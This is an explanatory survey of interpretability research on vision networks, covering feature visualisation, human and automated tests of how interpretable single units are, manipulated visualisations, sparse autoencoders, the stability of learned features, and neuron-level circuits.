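Photographs show how a unit behaves on real inputs, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate it only moderately. But things in photographs often occur together. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, which makes it hard to tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

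An optimised image should contain only what raises the unit's activation. To make one, a program starts with random noise and computes the gradient of the activation, which gives the effect of a small change to each pixel. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times. For a first-layer filter at a single position, the gradient is the filter itself for every image. Each step adds a faint copy of the filter, so the method ends with the same picture that the weights give directly. For a deeper unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, and different starting points can lead to different pictures.

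Erhan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009, with few constraints on the image. Unconstrained optimisation mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Distill article that popularised the technique, describes fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate units strongly and seem closely related to adversarial examples. These patterns appear to come partly from layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

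In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus started from real photographs instead. Their deconvolutional network runs a unit's activation backwards through the layers to reconstruct the part of the image that caused it. Most other researchers kept optimising and added regularisers, which push the image towards something more natural. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new ones and obtained more recognisable pictures. A typical objective now looks like this:

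$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[a(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\text{TV}(\tau(x))\bigr]$$

Here *a* is the unit's activation, usually averaged over all positions, and τ is a small random change to the image, such as a shift or rotation. Averaging over these changes removes patterns that work only in one exact position. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a row of four pixels, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the single step 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. The penalty therefore mainly reduces fine noise, though it also discourages real fine texture.

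Stronger regularisers give more lifelike pictures, but they also influence what the pictures show. When some researchers had a separate generative network produce the image, it was unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave, which keeps the image close to natural ones, and optimises only the phases, which determine where the peaks fall. This produced clear pictures for large modern networks without a generator.

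A single optimised image can also be misleading. The picture for one InceptionV1 unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

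### Pictures from vision transformers

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues adapted feature visualisation to vision transformers. In their main model, ViT-B/16, each patch has a vector of 768 entries at most stages and 3,072 inside the MLP. To visualise one entry, they optimised an image to maximise that entry's sum over all patches. They penalised the image's total variation and, at each of 400 steps, randomly shifted the image, changed its colours and added noise.

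For keys, queries and values, the pictures mostly showed high-frequency adversarial patterns and looked alike in early and deep layers. For MLP neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity, the same procedure gave recognisable images. One neuron's picture resembled gravel. The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

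Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that a transformer must represent so many concepts with 768 entries that each entry responds to several of them, while the wider MLP has enough entries to represent them separately. In support of this, pictures for the inputs of attention layers were roughly meaningful in early layers and got worse with depth, as one would expect if deeper layers represent more features.

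But the MLP neurons also differ from the keys, queries and values in having a privileged basis, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity. The coordinates of the other vectors can be mixed without changing the output, so a picture of one coordinate could look like a jumble even if there were fewer features than dimensions. The experiment changed the width and the basis together, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later applied sparse autoencoders to the final outputs of vision transformers, most of which were also 768 entries wide, and found directions that people could interpret fairly well. A vector of this width can therefore contain recognisable features. But sparse autoencoders can both change the axes and separate overlapping features, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right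 either.

The successful pictures were much like those from convolutional networks. Early layers responded to edges and textures, and deeper ones to parts and then whole objects. MLP neurons also tended to be active where their feature appeared in the image, although attention lets any patch affect any other.

In the last layer, by contrast, neurons were active fairly evenly across the image. A classifier trained on the class token normally got 84.2 per cent of images right, and still averaged 75.75 per cent when given a single patch's vector instead. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last layer works like the averaging step at the end of many convolutional networks. The patches may still keep their own detail, however. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to reconstruct images from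 a transformer's activations, and recovered fine detail even from the end of a ViT-B/16.

Ghiasi and colleagues thought the optimised images from transformers had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so they tested whether transformers make more use of backgrounds. With the main object masked, four vision transformers had a normalised top-five accuracy of 28 to 34 per cent, compared with 16 to 20 per cent for four convolutional networks.

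Training also affected the pictures. Transformers trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions, had neurons for broad themes such as music or death, while those trained only to classify images had neurons for particular objects or backgrounds.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to use this method in their study. When they reduced the added noise, the pictures became unintelligible again, and they argue that with the noise the procedure is in effect a random search for activating images. Their objection weakens the case that gradient ascent works on transformers as it does on convolutional networks, but it doesn't make the pictures wrong, because a random search can still find images that activate a neuron strongly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) has since applied a single framework to both architectures,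 including their intermediate layers.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

A picture may look meaningful without helping people predict what the unit does. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw one set of images that activated a unit strongly and another that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

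The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, but researchers usually want to explain how a unit behaves on natural images. In a follow-up study, participants predicted how covering part of an image would affect a unit, and optimised images again helped no more than photographs.

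Zimmermann and colleagues extended the two-choice task to nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly in around 80 per cent of trials for every network. If people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in about 60 per cent of trials. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every network where the researchers tested both.

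The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than InceptionV1, a much less accurate classifier that was almost a decade old at the time of the study. But most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so its low score suggests that attention isn't the only possible reason for a decline. The study is better evidence that larger and more accurate networks have not become easier to interpret than it is evidence that transformers are harder to interpret.

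The choice of units also affects the comparison. In the vision transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues followed Ghiasi and colleagues in testing only MLP units. The scores therefore leave out the parts that had produced noise, which probably include some of the least clear units. In most of the convolutional networks, they sampled convolutional layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of whole blocks. They skipped the first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect those filters directly, so the scores also leave out the clearest units in these networks.

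The task was also easy, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. The researchers repeated it for two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimised images. People had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other images.

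### Guessing by elimination

Participants could sometimes choose correctly without understanding what activates a unit. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the correct choice.

Colin and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original study, participants had scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. The gain over the new baselines is therefore larger for the transformer, at 26 or 27 points, than for ResNet-50, at 23.

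Another reasonable correction is to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain it could have made. That maximum was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, so the two networks achieved 58 and 57 per cent of their possible gains, which is practically a tie. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is arguably also part of understanding it. The control covered only two networks, but it shows that a three-point difference on this task can't settle which architecture is easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues used different tasks in their main study, but that study compares only vision transformers with each other.

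Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-choice task with a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For a test image *q*, let *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) and *s*(*q*, *E*⁻) be its average similarity to the strongly and weakly activating references. The estimated probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating test image *q*⁺ and the weakly activating one *q*⁻ is

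$$p=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+})-\Delta(q^{-})]\bigr),\qquad \Delta(q)=s(q,E^{+})-s(q,E^{-})$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to human scores. The average of *p* over several trials correlated with human scores at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Human scores for single units are noisy, so even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82.

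The researchers applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from each network's lowest-scoring units. Wider layers generally scored higher. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation for the MLP neurons, although width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. In an exploratory test, the features of sparse autoencoders scored no better than a network's original units.

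Elimination can also raise this score. If both test images are equally similar to the strongly activating references, those terms cancel and leave *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻). This difference is positive, and *p* is above one half, whenever the weakly activating test image is more similar to the weakly activating references than the strongly activating test image is.

A unit may also score high only because it detects something simple. A ResNet-50's score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learned detectors of colours and simple shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones. If so, part of InceptionV1's lead could come from simpler features.

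### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images depict almost anything. Suppose unit *F* detects feathers and unit *D* detects doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during optimisation. In simplified form, they then built a new unit

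$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max(0,\;F-k(1-E))$$

where *k* is larger than any activation of *D* or *F*. On a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During optimisation *E* is 0, so *A* equals *D*. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. Changing the pictures of every unit in InceptionV1's last layer this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

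Another method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that become active only at those extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few networks are likely to contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's optimised image with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Different edges and textures could explain the low similarity in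 early layers, but by the middle of the network we would expect an optimised image of a cat to activate some of the same object-part detectors as a photograph of one.

This is a serious problem for pictures of whole classes. It is less clear how much it affects the hidden units that the Circuits researchers labelled, because the test used only last-layer units, whose correct labels are known in advance.

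Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, together with those two activations, generally don't determine how a unit responds to anything else. This is true even of some very simple functions. Take two units with two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

*f* and *g* both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their pictures are identical, but at (1, 0) *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. The theorem covers neural networks in general, including trained ones, and a better optimiser would not change this. The theorem depends on what is known about the unit and its inputs. If we knew that these units were linear and limited the norm of the input instead of each entry, the best input would be proportional to the weights and would reveal them, as it does for a first-layer filter.

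The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures may still be informative about the units that training produces. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, participants shown optimised images did much better than chance on extreme photographs but performed near chance on less extreme ones. The near-chance results are more in line with the theorem, since a unit's maximum may reveal little about the rest of its range.

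Geirhos and colleagues accept that the pictures are useful for exploration but advise against using them to confirm an explanation. They also recommend combining them with photographs, as the Circuits researchers did, although someone with access to the network can manipulate its top photographs too. In the masking experiment on transformers, the pictures only suggested that backgrounds mattered, and researchers tested this by measuring accuracy. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, researchers could also check their explanation by using it to set the weights of a working circuit by hand. A label for a transformer's MLP neuron is harder to check this way because the relevant weights are hard to interpret.

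## How do sparse autoencoders find features in activations?

Polysemantic units and the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates have no useful labels, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions in the activations. An SAE is a small, separate network that they train on activations recorded from the network under study, whose weights stay fixed. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them.

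### The algorithm

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard equations. An encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a list of scores *z*, one per dictionary direction, and a decoder turns the scores back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

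The columns of *W*_dec are the dictionary directions. There are usually many more of them than *x* has entries. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the size of each active entry, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers also fix the length of each direction or include it in the penalty, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty almost zero by pairing tiny entries with very long directions.

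The three directions from the superposition example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120° apart and can serve as a dictionary with one entry per feature. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the activation *x*. An activation of strength 2 along the second direction is the vector (−1, 1.73), and its scores are (−1, 2, −1). Keeping only the largest score and multiplying it by its direction gives back (−1, 1.73) exactly. A ReLU has the same effect here because the other two scores are negative.

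The sparsity condition is needed because different scores can reconstruct the same vector. The three directions add up to zero, so the scores (1, 3, 1) rebuild the same vector as (0, 2, 0). The L1 penalty is 5λ for the first list and 2λ for the second, so training favours the second. However, the penalty also shrinks the scores. If the SAE gives the second direction a score of *a*, the loss is (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the score is 1.8 instead of 2.

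A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest scores, and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

None of these encoders is perfect. If the first two features in the example are both active with strength 1, the scores are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the rebuilt vector is only half as long as it should be. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but a single feature of strength 2 would then get a score of 4 instead of 2.

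A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a privileged basis. If someone rotated the residual stream, a dictionary rotated the same way would produce the same scores.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

An SAE doesn't label its features, so researchers name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it, much as they do for single units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look simpler than it is.

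In a vision transformer, the place where a feature is active can also mislead, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP that they call "despair". On one image its most active patch was bare floor, but tracing the activation back to the input patches showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. When they added patches to a blank image in order of importance, the traced patches restored the activation faster than the patches where the feature had been most active. They also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. The share that were active far from their cause was close to zero in the early layers and peaked at about 14 per cent in a late layer.

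Naming thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers often use a language model to name them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a procedure from work on text. They cut each image into a 4×4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. Given the captions from five strongly activating images and the feature's activation in each cell, a language model proposed a concept. It then used that concept to predict the activations for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

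Even an accurate prediction of when a feature is active doesn't establish that the network uses it. For that, researchers change the feature's score from *zᵢ* to some other value *zᵢ′* and let the network continue from the altered vector:

$$x'=x+(z_i'-z_i)\,d_i$$

Here *dᵢ* is the feature's direction. Setting *zᵢ′* to zero removes the feature, and setting it to a large value turns the feature on strongly. Because the edit adds only the difference, it doesn't change the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

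A good edit should also leave unrelated attributes unchanged. In RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, an experimenter replaces some of the feature scores for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the chosen features encode only the country, the model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

### New features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained SAEs on five of InceptionV1's early layers, using activations from ten positions in each training image, and focused particularly on the curve detectors.

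On the same kind of synthetic drawings that earlier researchers had used, some SAE features closely matched the known curve-detecting units. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered. The network represented those curves as combinations of units.

Three SAE features accounted for most of the activity of one unit that responds to curves in two orientations. Two of them each detected one of the curves, and the third detected both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, which supports the suspicion, though the double-curve feature did not disappear.

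Other units split in a similar way. A detector of boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A unit that earlier researchers could not categorise contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton first trained SAEs on individual branches in two of the layers, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later SAE covering a whole layer showed that many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which may be one reason why researchers who studied single units did so well with curves.

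Gorton presents these as examples from a very early study, not a systematic survey. They still show that examining a convolutional network one unit at a time can miss real structure, even though every channel has a ReLU.

### Features in vision transformers

Much of the recent work on images concerns CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of images without labels. Olson and colleagues tested whether SAE features in DINOv2 correspond to general categories. For each feature, they listed the image classes that activated it, found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them, and calculated the share of that category's classes on the list. In one late layer, 90 features were each activated by every class in a category of several classes. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

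Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features, or about one in a thousand, covered more than 99 per cent of a category. Only six of the same number of random directions did so, and none of the network's 61,440 original units did. The remaining SAE features aren't necessarily failures, since a detector of fur or shadows would score badly on this test.

Olson and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the SAE's scores instead of on the original activations. Accuracy rose slightly for DINOv2, from 83.2 to 83.8 per cent, and fell for a convolutional ResNet, from 80.1 to 78.3 per cent. The ResNet had been trained only on ImageNet, which they think explains its result, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of convolution. DINOv2's accuracy also fell on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images, from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent.

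Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 directions for a version of DINOv2 with 768 entries per token. Eight directions per token were enough to reproduce more than 88 per cent of the variation. They then asked which features matter for different tasks. If a simple linear readout with weights *W* performs the task, its output can be rewritten in terms of features:

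$$Wx\approx W\,(W_{\text{dec}}\,z)=(W\,W_{\text{dec}})\,z$$

The matrix in the last brackets shows how strongly each feature affects each output, and multiplying by the feature's average activation gives its importance.

For several animal classes, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. These "elsewhere" features vanished when the researchers masked the animal, so they were not background detectors. From an ordinary heat map, a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the grass around a rabbit. All 50 of the most important features for outlining objects were active along object borders. The main features for estimating depth fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. The texture group resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

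Some features reflect the transformer's design. This DINOv2 model has four extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only on registers and seemed to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Only one feature was active only on the class token.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) gets similar features without a separate SAE by enforcing sparsity while CLIP itself is trained. These features apply to both images and text, and the model remains competitive on other tasks.

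### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

Researchers can easily find persuasive examples in a dictionary with thousands of entries, so they also use general measures of quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on these measures mean that an SAE has found the right features.

One experiment tested four types of SAE on artificial activations whose features were known. Each activation vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. Each SAE had the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation but found only three of the 3,200 directions, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong dictionary. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did similarly badly,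 while a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the TopK SAE found 43 per cent and the others found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most common features.

Nobody has a list of the right features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted, using the language model Gemma 2 2B. They froze the decoder at random directions in one version and the encoder in another. A "soft-frozen" version let the dictionary directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or higher.

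| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE could still learn a great deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, which gives it a component of 0.6 along a new direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on some measures. They rebuilt only about 60% of the variation, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. However, a frozen random decoder sometimes detected concepts as well as a trained one. With more than 70,000 features to choose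 from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems fair, because the comparison is strong evidence that researchers should report a baseline alongside a high interpretability score, but weaker evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing useful.

The usual measures for vision SAEs also disagree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures on 27 SAEs, covering three designs, three image encoders and three datasets. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations ran in the unexpected direction. For example, sparser SAEs had more overlap between their dictionary directions, although the theory behind SAEs suggests that sparse features should have nearly perpendicular directions. The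 language model's interpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to test whether the images that activate a feature are alike.

The researchers checked their interpretability score against human judgements, but only for 14 images and two features, which people mostly recognised as branches and water. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A feature could also score low because the captioning model leaves out the detail that the feature responds to.

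In the study's SAEs with a plain ReLU, about half of all features were active at once, so their activations were not very sparse. The largest overlap between two of their feature directions was identical to four decimal places across all three datasets and for two different encoders, which suggests that training had barely moved these dictionaries from their random starting points. They still reconstructed more than 92 per cent of the variation, and they had higher interpretability scores than the TopK SAEs in all nine comparisons. The weak correlations may therefore not hold for better-trained SAEs, but the results fit Korznikov and colleagues' warning about random dictionaries.

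Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer a partial answer. They used photographs of birds that people had already annotated with attributes such as breast pattern. For each attribute, they looked for up to three SAE features such that at least one was active when the attribute was present and none was active otherwise. Then they had an image generator change a single attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and checked the results by hand. The score for the edited images is

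$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

where each Δ is the change in how often the matched features are active. Suppose the features for "spotted" go from active in 20 per cent of images to 50 per cent, and those for "solid" fall from 60 to 40 per cent. The score is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

This score fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the match with human annotations also dropped clearly. A common measure of the similarity between a feature's images hardly changed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves the relations between images was higher without training. So at least some tests can detect that a vision SAE has learned something. But an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen one, and the comparison didn't include any partly frozen SAEs.

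The edits also exposed features that merely correlated with an attribute. In TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to about 2,000 entries, but their response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then got much worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Every SAE also did much worse than classifiers trained directly on the attributes, so a good deal of the information in the activations was missing from individual features.

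### Features that change from run to run

If an SAE finds the features a network uses, training it again should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by repeating the training with only the random starting values changed. Runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

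Features that change between runs may matter less than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

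The unstable features were not simply noise either. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 30° and 120°. The two share no direction, but both have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace in every run but divided it up differently.

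Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to the training data can substantially change the dictionary. Its method requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and Fel and colleagues used it for DINOv2. This constraint makes dictionaries more repeatable, partly because the SAE has fewer directions to choose from. Repeatability is not evidence that the network itself uses those directions.

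### Concepts that are not single directions

The idea that a feature is a single direction does not always hold, for example when a feature occupies a plane with no preferred directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and dates, in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for these concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces, and the days of the week form a loop. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

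The three dictionary directions in the earlier example can represent any point on a circle in a plane, with at most two active at a time. An SAE could also learn a separate feature for each day, so that only one is active at a time. Both dictionaries are sparse and reconstruct the activations, but a person reading the individual features would describe the two sets very differently.

In practice, the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each active on a stretch of it. They needed far more features than the curve has dimensions. In the curve for calendar years, some features followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

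This could explain several complaints about SAEs. A curve can be divided in many ways, so different runs give different features. Strengthening one feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be why such interventions often work poorly. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the pieces by finding features whose activity was linked, including features that were rarely active together. The procedure recovered the groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for degrees of scientific uncertainty. They still consider it an unreliable workaround because many features belong partly to several groups.

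Fel and colleagues have similar doubts about DINOv2. The dictionary directions learned from it overlapped more than random ones would, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black. Three features that encoded position were active across the entire dataset, so the representation isn't purely sparse either. The researchers suggest that each token is a sum of mixtures, for example a point among animals close to "rabbit" plus a point among colours close to "brown". Attention could produce such sums, since each head takes a weighted average of values and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. This is still a hypothesis, with some suggestive evidence.

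### Is a learned dictionary needed?

SAEs became popular for language models largely because researchers believed that individual neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions how far this belief justifies a learned dictionary. It compares neurons with SAE features by counting how many of each are needed to explain a behaviour.

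Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". Let *m* be the average difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. A circuit *C* is the set of neurons or features that stay active as normal, while all others are fixed at their average values. Its faithfulness is

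$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the full model and ∅ means that everything is fixed. If *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything fixed and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

Earlier comparisons underestimated neurons partly because they measured the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, just before the MLP's second matrix, circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a modest advantage, but it disappeared with a better method of estimating how much each neuron matters. This method holds attention patterns, normalisation and gates at their values for the current input, then takes a single gradient. With it, about 200 neurons were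 enough for nearly perfect results, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed.

They also studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 important neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

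So a learned dictionary isn't necessary for finding small, effective circuits in a transformer's MLPs, at least on these tasks. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Similarly, in Zimmermann and colleagues' automated test on image models, SAE features scored no better than the original units.

The result doesn't mean that neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could respond to a dozen unrelated things and still be one of only 200 that matter for verb agreement, and its label from that task might be useless elsewhere. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they used automatically generated descriptions to help. The curve features in InceptionV1 also show that some structure is visible only in combinations of units, even where each unit has its own nonlinearity.

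Neurons cannot replace dictionaries in the residual stream or the outputs of attention layers, which have no neurons and whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. Researchers still need some way of choosing directions to describe what those vectors contain. For MLPs, a new dictionary method should now have to do better than the existing neurons.

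## How are connections between features traced?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifies the features active at one point in a network, but not how they produce the features at the next point. In a transformer, the path between these points may include an attention layer and an MLP. The MLP is hard to trace through because an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

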